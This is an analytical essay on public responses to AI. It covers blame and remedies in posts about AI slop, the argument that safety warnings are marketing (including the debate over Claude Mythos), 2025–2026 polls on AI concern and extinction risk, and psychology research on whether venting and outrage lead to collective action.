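In the slop study, 60 posts and comments assigned responsibility to somebody, but only 24 described doing something about slop. Most of the tactics were individual, such as blocking channels, cancelling subscriptions or erasing a viewing history, though a few people mentioned petitions and protests. One angry post told readers to use the platform's feedback function "or nothing will change" and to share the appeal. That post has an addressee, a next step and a demand that is at least clear from the context.

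The choice of culprit matters because it suggests a remedy.

| Who is to blame | Remedy this suggests | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| A named chief executive | A reversed decision, a resignation or a lawsuit | The executive, the board or a court |
| "Tech bros", the men who run and promote technology firms | Less power for the whole group | Nobody in particular, until someone proposes a law |
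| A platform's payments and recommendations | Different payment rules, or a working filter | The platform or its regulator |
| People who make, use or share AI content | Shame, personal restraint or a forum ban | The users themselves or a forum's moderators |
| Safety campaigners | Calmer language, or silence | The campaigners |

Criticism that names a person doesn't always include a demand that the person can act on. After Mark Zuckerberg liked an AI-generated image on Facebook, one commenter wrote "Mark Zuckerberg is AI slop", which turned a word for content into an insult for a person. Others called creators "sloppers" or spoke of "human slop". These jokes are memorable, but they contain no demand that their targets could meet. By contrast, someone who blames TikTok's payment scheme, which Li and Banks describe as rewarding creators for volume and speed, can ask TikTok to change it.

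Posts that blame users may also put off worried workers who use AI themselves. One commenter, for example, pictured people "wasting several gallons of water to trick a bunch of grandmas". Any individual restraint such posts encouraged would achieve little.

People who blame safety campaigners treat the warnings as the harm. Sam Altman did this in April 2026, when he said after the attack on his home that neither doom talk nor the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI had helped. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* questioned who had made the debate so heated in the first place. The question is fair, since Altman had said "We face existential risk" in 2023. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* quotes that remark as an early example of selling through fear.

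### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics blame the companies for their warnings too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) separates three versions of the charge. The first is hype, in which companies warn that AI could kill everyone so that customers will think it capable enough to run an office. The second is distraction, in which companies use the warnings to crowd out other concerns on purpose. The third is regulatory capture, in which companies use the danger to persuade governments that only a few large firms should be allowed to build AI.

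All three came up in the argument over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, reported a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. Because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software, Anthropic did not release it generally and instead gave access to a small group of organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. In an interview for Core Memory's *The Great Reset at OpenAI*, Altman called this "fear-based marketing". According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared it to a company announcing that it has built a bomb and was about to drop it on you, then offering to sell you a shelter for $100 million, but only if it picks you as a customer. He added that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, which is the capture version. Altman runs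 Anthropic's main competitor, and he conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that some future models would need a different kind of release.

The critics have precedents. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous and later released it. The Straits Times argues that the only result was more curiosity about the company. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites an example from the 1970s, when the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl coined "fear, uncertainty and doubt" to denounce an aggressive style of marketing. But that phrase usually describes attempts to make buyers afraid of a competitor's product. A company that makes people afraid of its own product needs something else to sell them, which is why the shelter is essential to Altman's comparison.

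Individual stories can also mislead. Writers such as Yuval Noah Harari have repeated an account from OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 as a scary story. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and human interventions that had made the episode possible, and calls such stories the best advertising money can't buy. A company can answer this complaint by publishing the missing details.

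Defenders of Anthropic reply that withholding Mythos was expensive. The podcaster Rob Wiblin estimated that releasing it could have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against Credulous AI Hype* questions where that figure came from and suggests that the model may not have been ready. If so, Anthropic gave up little and gained publicity before selling shares.

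Outside tests are more informative than guesses about motives. In the forum thread *Anthropic is testing ‘Mythos,’ its ‘most powerful AI model ever’* (2026), a user dismissed the announcement as "a PR marketing post" and cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that progress was only gradual. But the passage the user quoted reported "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains part of the confusion. Some testers had used an early version that was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, whereas Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. The claim that Mythos was unusually capable therefore had substance, even if the announcement was also good publicity.

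Alexander's main reply is that the people giving these warnings are sincere. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI to warn about AI and risked losing $2 million in shares. This is strong evidence against a marketing plot, since people rarely advertise a company years before it exists or risk a fortune to help a former employer's sales.

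This argument is weaker against critics who don't allege a plot. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real and argues that warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Jacob Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt", and Serazio's answer is that a sincere warning can still impress investors. Neither Coxon's motives nor Amodei's history can settle that claim, because it is about the effects of warnings. Serazio's own research suggests, though only weakly, that warnings are not the preferred pitch. The themes of more than seventy television commercials for AI included efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs, so companies that buy airtime seem to prefer selling convenience. Investors may respond to a different pitch than television viewers do.

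The versions also lead to different demands. Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), wants attention to return to environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise treats the companies and their environmental damage as the greater threat. Legislatures can address those harms. A commenter who writes only "it's all marketing" gives readers a reason to ignore the warning but nothing to do instead. Sceptics and worried people could both ask for independent tests of any model a company calls too dangerous to release, because the results would expose hype as well as real danger.

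### Venting and shared hopelessness

Someone who posts "our generation is cooked" isn't asking for anything. "Cooked" is slang for finished or beyond saving, and people use it loosely. Core Memory's description of the Altman interview mentions a question about "whether we're cooked", and Li and Banks found the word in complaints about declining platforms. Writing "I'm scared" leaves open what might help, but a person who seriously means "we're cooked" is both expressing fear and denying efficacy, by claiming that nothing will help. By writing "our", the person also speaks for a whole generation, including people who may be organising.

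Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied how such feelings appear in two subreddits, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. They collected 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 and used language models to develop 14 themes and assign each post its main one. Of the 1,185 posts in their published breakdown, 39 per cent were mainly about people's struggles with their own chatbot use, including addiction, relapse and recovery. Another 12 per cent were about existential risk and AI systems that escape control, and 7.5 per cent were about ethics, governance and policy.

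Fear was most prominent in posts about control and technical risk. One user felt "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI and panicked about dying young. Zhu and colleagues also describe users building stories of risk together, listing one consequence after another and pointing readers to what others are saying. Users predict that fake videos will make all video evidence worthless, that people will then dispute the facts of history, that chatbots will kill off websites, and that nearly every job except manual labour will disappear.

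A long list of feared harms can make disaster feel more certain than it is. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the one before it does. The whole story has about a 17 per cent chance of coming true, even though each step sounds likely. But if the list contains five independent harms, each with a 70 per cent chance, at least one is almost certain to happen. People who write long, frightened posts rarely explain which kind of list they are giving, so readers have to work it out.

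The evidence that users do this together is limited. Zhu and colleagues classified posts one at a time and did not trace how a story grew from reply to reply, so they inferred the process from posts that resemble and refer to one another. They also relied on software to label emotions. Anger was highest in the group of themes that included policy advocacy, but that group also covered technical faults and platform failures, so the people calling for rules were not necessarily the angry ones.

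Some of the distressed posts went beyond venting. People in r/ChatbotAddiction described deleting apps, rebuilding routines and supporting one another through relapses. These steps are valuable for recovery, but they do not change the chatbot. Some users in the study wanted AI development to proceed "slowly and carefully", but did not direct that demand at anyone. Another described repeated failures to "reach a human" through an automated service and dreaded a future at the mercy of "apathetic AI agents". In the researchers' summary, the user makes no request, although Gallego's call-centre bill was meant to fix a similar problem. A reply with the bill's name and a senator's phone number would have shown the user what to ask for and whom to call.

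## What surveys show about public concern and its rank among other worries

Unlike Reddit posts and memes, polls include people who might never bring up AI themselves. Pollsters also weight the answers to resemble those of a whole population. Most polls from 2026 show that Americans are uneasy about AI and want more regulation, but very few consider AI one of the country's main problems.

### Concern since 2021

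Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Of the 3,488 adults surveyed between 22 and 28 June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent felt both equally. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern came in the first two years, which included ChatGPT's release. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising and reached 55 per cent, a majority for the first time.

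Jobs are a large part of the worry. In the same survey, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and 5 per cent expected more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among young adults, from 61 to 73 per cent.

Using AI has not reassured people. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 49 per cent used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Yet 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16 per cent expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, at 48 per cent, although younger adults are the heaviest users of ChatGPT. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, with 31 per cent expecting a negative effect and 23 per cent a positive one. Members of the professional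 forums on Reddit also used AI while worrying about it.

Other pollsters got similar results with different questions. In an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March, 57 per cent said AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 34 per cent said the reverse. In a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 42 per cent expected AI's effect on the country over the next decade to be negative and 17 per cent positive. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 63 per cent of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13 per cent thought it helps.

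Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reported that, by contrast, 56 per cent of the 2,011 registered voters whom HarrisX interviewed in July had a favourable view of AI and 36 per cent an unfavourable one. Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, reported that only 26 per cent of voters in the NBC poll had positive feelings about AI and 46 per cent had negative ones. NBC offered "neutral" as an answer, and more than a quarter of its voters took neither side, compared with 8 per cent in the HarrisX poll. If HarrisX pushed people to choose, that could explain its higher favourable share, but it should also have raised the unfavourable share, which was ten points lower than NBC's. The HarrisX result therefore looks like an outlier, and the neutral option explains only part of the difference.

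People can also give a hopeful answer to one question and a worried answer to the next, so the same survey can be reported as showing optimism or pessimism. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45 per cent of Americans agreed that AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, and 35 per cent that it will make life worse. But 70 per cent expected harmful unintended outcomes, and 52 per cent expected valuable ones. Those two shares total 122 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents expected both.

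The British government's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. Almost all had heard of AI, and 74 per cent were concerned that it might produce inaccurate information. This worry is closer to Reddit users' complaints about false output than to talk of extinction.

### Extinction and loss of control

Polls about extinction vary far more than polls about general concern. Android Central reported a poll that YouGov conducted for Yahoo in late October 2025. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covered an online poll of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*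 (2026) followed two weeks later. The table paraphrases the polls' questions.

| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | Late October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
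| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

Politico's 63 per cent combines the 17 per cent who thought AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and the 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. Without the last group, the figure is 37 per cent. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 per cent think AI "could destroy humanity one day", which is accurate but easy to misread as a prediction. Quinnipiac's figure is higher still because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, for example, may be very concerned.

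The first two polls are harder to reconcile, since both asked about likelihood and their results are 26 points apart. They used different samples and probably different answer options, which are likelier reasons for the gap than a sharp drop in fear between October and June, given how much fear the September polls found. But Public First did its interviews while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news, so its result may not reflect opinion in a quieter month.

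Accounts of a narrower fear, losing control of AI, also conflict. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern has held steady at around 60 per cent in various polls, though they acknowledge that other polls suggest a decline in concern about AI harms. Another account, of unclear origin, describes a fall in concern about loss of control from 67 to 36 per cent. The steady figure has better support, since 63 per cent of respondents in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it at least somewhat likely that humans will become unable to control AI.

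A fall from 67 to 36 per cent would mean that people had changed their minds only if both figures came from the same question. Different questions can produce very different figures even within one poll. In Quinnipiac's, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about human survival, but only 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents than about people using AI to do harm, while 52 per cent were more concerned about the latter. Treating the 73 and 33 per cent as answers to the same question would suggest a drop that never happened. Calling concern "steady" requires the same care, because the polls behind that description may also have used different questions.

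Support for a pause also depends on the alternatives offered. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause development to reduce the risks and 31 per cent wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Milder demands are more popular. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Annenberg survey, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

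In the Politico poll, about half of the respondents thought that AI executives sincerely believe their warnings, and 26 per cent called the warnings a marketing strategy, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. People can think executives are sincere without trusting them, however, and Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

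### Why a serious worry can rank low

People can say they are very concerned about many issues at once, so to measure salience, a pollster has to ask them to choose among issues. For example, a voter who is very concerned about AI, but who can't pay the rent and has a parent waiting for surgery, would say so if asked about AI. Without contradiction, the same voter would probably name housing or health care as the country's biggest problem.

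The Seismic Foundation measured this gap in June 2025 by surveying about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the foundation, and their colleagues report that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and test messages for doing so, so they had no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant.

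They attribute this to people seeing AI less as a separate problem than as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than respondents in general. If that explanation is right, a ranking understates the concern a campaign could draw on, because someone who expects to lose their job to AI may well answer "unemployment". But a politician reading the results would see a demand for jobs, which a subsidy or a tax cut might satisfy without any rule on AI.

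In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not give AI that priority. So roughly one in fourteen of the voters who thought extinction likely gave AI priority (about 2 of 27 percentage points), compared with one in eighteen of the rest (about 4 of 73). Rounding makes these fractions rough, but people who expected AI to end humanity were apparently little more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

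Jain argued that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compared this to abortion. Polls already showed that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. The Argument's poll offers some support for this view. For most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation, but they did not oppose one for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain still considered it too early to know the political consequences.

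Trippenbach and colleagues note that when few voters rank an issue highly, elites and institutions have more influence over policy than public opinion does. A legislator who ignores the 86 per cent who want safety standards may lose few votes if almost all of them are voting on prices.

### Rankings in 2026

Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026), the category for advances in computers and technology stayed at 1 per cent or less in every month from April to October. In October, 26 per cent named the government, 17 per cent inflation and 5 per cent health care. Coxon's resignation post had reached an enormous audience the month before, but AI was still not a leading concern on this measure. However, a question that allows one main answer would miss AI rising from twentieth to tenth among a respondent's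 worries.

Pew found much the same in July, when it asked registered voters which issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report that 29 per cent named an economic issue and fewer than 4 per cent named AI. Congressional staff seem to have judged voters' priorities correctly. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' April survey of senior staff, found that 93 per cent put inflation among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 6 per cent put AI or data centres there.

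Surveys with longer lists of issues show more change in public concern. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people in January and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but found that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that in the firm's polling AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. Both results can be true if those three issues ranked even lower. All three have large, established campaigns, so an issue can evidently support a lot of organising without ranking high among voters as a whole.

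Over half of voters in the November midterm elections told exit pollsters that AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and roughly nine in ten chose government corruption and about as many chose the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick a single issue from a list, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

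The gap between how concerned Americans are about AI and how highly they rank it among other issues has therefore narrowed somewhat. AI started low in the ranking and has passed some lesser issues, but it remains far below prices. It is less clear whether the same has happened in the other four countries that Seismic surveyed. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) covered 107 countries, where people's main concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety.

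Neither American party has won over the people who are worried about AI. In Pew's July survey, 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI, the highest figure among the twelve policy areas it covered. The next highest was 33 per cent, for the budget deficit. NBC News found that 20 per cent thought Republicans would deal with AI better and 19 per cent thought Democrats would. Campaigners can therefore recruit from both sides, but worried voters can't express their concern simply by choosing a party.

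### News, worry and the question of cause

The Seismic survey links news habits to both worry and action. It divided respondents into 20 groups based on fifteen questions, each answered by choosing a position between two opposing statements. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", follows the news closely and uses AI avidly. Its members are also acutely worried about AI's risks and join protests and other civic action much more often than the average person in their country.

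The analysts singled out the Tech-Positive Urbanites and four other groups because these groups combined greater concern about AI, or greater exposure to it at work, with a greater readiness to act. The combination is therefore partly a result of how the analysts chose the groups. The Tech-Positive Urbanites are also more educated and more politically engaged than average, and either trait could lead someone to read the news, worry about AI and attend protests. So the survey doesn't establish that news made them worried or that worry made them act.

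Heavy news followers can be more worried about AI than light followers even if the news changes no one's mind. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 per cent of politically engaged people worry about AI, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, and that following the news has no effect on either group. If three-quarters of heavy followers are politically engaged but only a quarter of light followers are, a survey would find that 55 per cent of heavy followers are worried and 45 per cent of light followers are, a gap of ten points. Worry can also be the cause, since people who are already worried may look for more news about AI.

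The same problem affects links between worry and support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems if they saw greater risks in AI or had more trust in government, and less likely if they trusted AI companies. Fear may well lead people to want rules, but people who already favour regulating large companies may also be more ready to believe their products are dangerous.

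The link with trust in government suggests that fear is not the only factor, and that people also need to believe a rule will be enforced before they see a reason to demand it. Many people doubt that they have much influence. Seismic's respondents saw technological change as something that happens to them, and people in focus groups who cared deeply about jobs often treated retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. In the NBC poll, 59 per cent agreed that the country's economic and political systems are "stacked against people like me". That question was not about AI, but many people already hold this view when they hear a warning about AI.

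Repeated surveys give better clues about the influence of news than a single survey can. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation both happened between the two polls. But neither event touched most people's daily lives, so the question may have missed a rise in fear about the longer term.

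Some news stories seem to prompt people to look for remedies. Trippenbach and colleagues found that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement and picked up only in late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing makes it plausible that the coverage caused the increase, but people can search for regulation out of curiosity without supporting it. To learn whether such stories change opinions, pollsters would need to survey the same people before and after the coverage and record how much of it each person saw.

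## Experiments on whether anger, blame and venting lead to action

Surveys can show that worried people protest more than others, but not whether worry caused them to protest. Psychologists have tried to find out by provoking anger in experiments and by following supporters of real movements over time. They studied reactions to tuition fees, climate change and insults from strangers, not to AI. How far their findings apply to AI depends on how closely people angry about a data centre or a lost job resemble the people they studied.

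### Injustice, efficacy and identity

According to the social identity model of collective action, people join a protest when they feel their group is treated unjustly, believe the group can fix this by acting together, and identify with the group. Identifying with a group also makes people quicker to resent its mistreatment and more likely to believe it can succeed. When a stranger in the same field loses a contract, an illustrator may be angrier if she thinks of illustrators as "us" than if she sees the stranger as a competitor.

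Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, tested the model with three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. The meta-analyses covered 65 independent samples on injustice, 53 on efficacy and 64 on identity. The table gives each factor's average correlation with collective action. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and by convention .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large.

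| Measure of collective action | Injustice | Efficacy | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures, including attitudes to protest | .35 | .34 | .38 |
| Intention to act | .36 | .36 | .37 |
| Behaviour, including self-reports | .21 | .25 | .30 |

The correlations are weakest for behaviour, the outcome that matters most to a campaign. If half of a group feels a strong sense of injustice and half of the group protests, a correlation of .35 means that about 68 per cent of the aggrieved people protest, compared with 32 per cent of the others. With a correlation of .21, the figures are about 60 and 40 per cent. That difference would still be useful to an organiser, but a study that only asks about intentions will probably overstate it.

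Feeling angry about a situation predicts collective action better than judging it unfair. Emotional measures of injustice, such as agreement with a statement beginning "I feel angry because", had a correlation of .49 with collective action, compared with .34 for non-emotional measures. Identifying with a movement (.43) also predicted action better than identifying with a disadvantaged group (.34). Artists who post under #stopAIart may therefore be easier to mobilise than people who only think of themselves as artists.

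Many of the studies measured everything at once, so taking action could have produced the anger. But where researchers manipulated the sense of injustice, or measured it before the action, the average correlation was .37, almost the same as the .36 in the other studies. Van Zomeren and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence that a sense of injustice is a cause of action. Action probably also affects the sense of injustice. *Protesters as Passionate Economists* (2012) presents a related model in which taking part leads people to reassess their group's disadvantage, which inspires them to act again.

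Anger and hope don't reliably go together. In the 27 samples that measured all three factors, the correlation between injustice and efficacy was only .12. With the other factors held constant, scoring one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on either went with .28 standard deviations more action. On these figures, someone whose anger is one standard deviation above average but whose belief in success is one below would be no more ready to act than an average person. An enraged post that ends with "we're cooked" might therefore have no net effect on readers' willingness to act.

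More recent research on the climate movement has identified the same factors. Thomas, Bird and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,427 supporters of climate action in three waves over 12 months. Anger, moral conviction, identification with the group and belief in its efficacy all predicted intentions to take part in conventional activism. Because everyone in the study already supported the cause, the results tell us more about what keeps supporters willing to act than about what recruits outsiders.

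Van Zomeren and colleagues distinguished particular grievances, such as residents discovering plans for a wind farm, from disadvantages rooted in the structure of society. Injustice predicted action more strongly for particular grievances (.41 against .28), and so did efficacy (.39 against .25). Among disputes over AI, a town's discovery of plans for a data centre closely resembles the wind farm example. Injustice was also more strongly linked to action in occupational groups, such as farmers and nurses, than in other groups. The same may be true of illustrators, although the kind of grievance may explain the difference better than the occupation.

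Human extinction fits least well. It hasn't happened, it doesn't single out any group, and people who dread it may feel frightened, like the Reddit users who posted about loss of control, rather than cheated. Anger has also predicted action in research on AI, but campaigners against extinction would still have to build an identity that most potential supporters don't yet share.

### Whether venting drains anger

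According to the catharsis hypothesis, expressing anger reduces it. In the 1890s, Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud argued that bottled-up emotion could make people ill. Later versions compared anger to pressure in a closed container and held that people should release it a little at a time to prevent an explosion. If this were true, venting about AI could seriously reduce action, because people who had vented would have less anger left to motivate them to attend a council hearing.

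Since at least 1959, experiments have gone against the hypothesis that venting anger reduces hostility. That year, Hornberger had an accomplice insult people, then let half of them hammer nails for ten minutes. Those who had hammered were more hostile to the accomplice afterwards than those who hadn't.

*Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) describes a much larger test with 600 American students. Each wrote a paragraph on abortion and got it back with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" The critic was supposedly another student, but did not exist. Bushman assigned the students at random to three groups of 200. One group hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic, whose supposed photograph appeared on a screen. Another hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the third sat quietly for two minutes. The students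 also rated their mood and played a reaction game in which they could blast the critic with noise through headphones.

| Group | Anger (scale from 15 to 75) | Aggression (overall average is 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the bag and thought about the critic | 29.8 | 0.21 |
| Hit the bag and thought about fitness | 27.3 | 0.01 |
| Sat quietly | 26.3 | −0.21 |

Students who thought about the critic while punching were angrier and more aggressive than those who sat still, the opposite of what catharsis predicts. The differences were modest, at about three-tenths of a standard deviation. The fitness group did not differ significantly from the quiet group on either measure. Dwelling on the critic therefore seems to have mattered more than the punching, especially since the angrier group hit the bag fewer times on average than the fitness group (112 against 128).

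Bushman describes a 1998 experiment by Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema that is closer to posting on Reddit than hitting a bag is, because it involved writing. Students read about a professor who treated a student unfairly and imagined themselves in a similar position. Some then wrote about their emotions and themselves, while others wrote about something dull, such as the layout of the local post office. After 20 minutes, those who had written about themselves were angrier than the others.

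*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. It sorted activities by whether they raise or lower physical arousal, such as heart rate, and compared people who did them with people who didn't. Calming activities, such as meditation and muscle relaxation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations on average, so the average person who did them was calmer than about 74 per cent of those who didn't. Arousing activities, which included jogging, punching a bag and screaming into a pillow, had almost no effect on average (−0.02 standard deviations), though jogging increased anger and ball sports reduced it.

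The review's list of activities does not include posting online. Unlike screaming into a pillow, posting a rant can draw insulting replies from strangers. That makes it less likely that posting calms people down, but an experiment would have to confirm this.

Even if venting doesn't calm people, it may displace action by taking up time they could spend at meetings. Webb (2025) notes in *Upon The Moral Pedestal* that outrage can give people a sense of moral superiority as well as motivate them, and people who feel they have already taken a stand may see less need to do more. Bushman's experiment doesn't rule out either effect, because it gave the students no constructive way to act on their anger. It also doesn't imply that venting helps a cause by keeping people angry, because Bushman measured how loudly and for how long students would blast a critic with noise, not whether they would work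 for a cause.

### When words replace punishment

Economic games come closer to testing a choice between complaining and acting. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer punishes the proposer at the responder's own expense. *Heartbeat and Economic Decisions* describes an experiment by Xiao and Houser in which responders could also send the proposer a message for free. Responders with this option were less likely to reject unfair offers, so complaining seems to have substituted for punishment.

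*Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* helps explain why. The experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by letting the other down, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Players punished less when they could communicate their emotions to the other player, but not when they could only express them privately. It seems to have mattered that the wrongdoer would hear about the emotion, since releasing it was not enough. Bushman also cites a 1977 review by Geen and Quanty, which concluded that venting can lower physical arousal only if people direct it at whoever provoked them and don't expect retaliation.

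These results complicate the advice to address complaints to someone in power. An angry email to an AI company might satisfy its sender in a way that a rant to friends does not. But replacing punishment with words is not always a loss, because rejecting an offer only costs both players money, while a letter to a senator can help change a rule. The substitution would do the most harm to boycotts, in which people, like players who reject an offer, give something up to punish a company. Public posts are harder to classify because the executives they accuse may never read them.

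### Likes, shares and signatures

Unlike hitting a punching bag, venting on a social media platform can earn likes and shares. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets. Users whose outrage had earned such positive feedback were more likely to express outrage again. Psychologists call this tendency to repeat rewarded behaviour reinforcement learning.

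The researchers also ran two experiments, with 240 people in total, that support a causal reading. As participants received feedback on their choices, they selected more outraged posts over time. According to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, people with politically moderate networks were particularly sensitive to likes and shares. Someone who is only mildly annoyed about AI could therefore learn to sound furious. They may not become furious, though, and the social identity model concerns what people feel.

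Psychologists disagree about whether online outrage helps the causes it serves. Spring, Cameron and Cikara argued in 2018 that researchers had neglected its benefits, which include drawing attention to a cause. Brady and Crockett replied in 2019 that online outrage may be partly a performance and may replace further action, and Spring and colleagues answered them the same year. The two sides partly agree, since Crockett also says that moral outrage plays a crucial role in social and political change, though she blames the platforms' business model for amplifying it.

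Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for both sides in *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*. They collected 1.29 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 Change.org petitions, used software to score the posts' language, and compared the scores with the numbers of likes, reposts and signatures. The table shows the approximate change associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each kind of language.

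| Language in posts | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | 10% more | No change |
| Agency, such as "we act" | 3% fewer | 12% more |
| Group identity, such as "we" and "us" | 3% more | 10% more |
| Care for others, such as "generous" | No clear change | 16% more |

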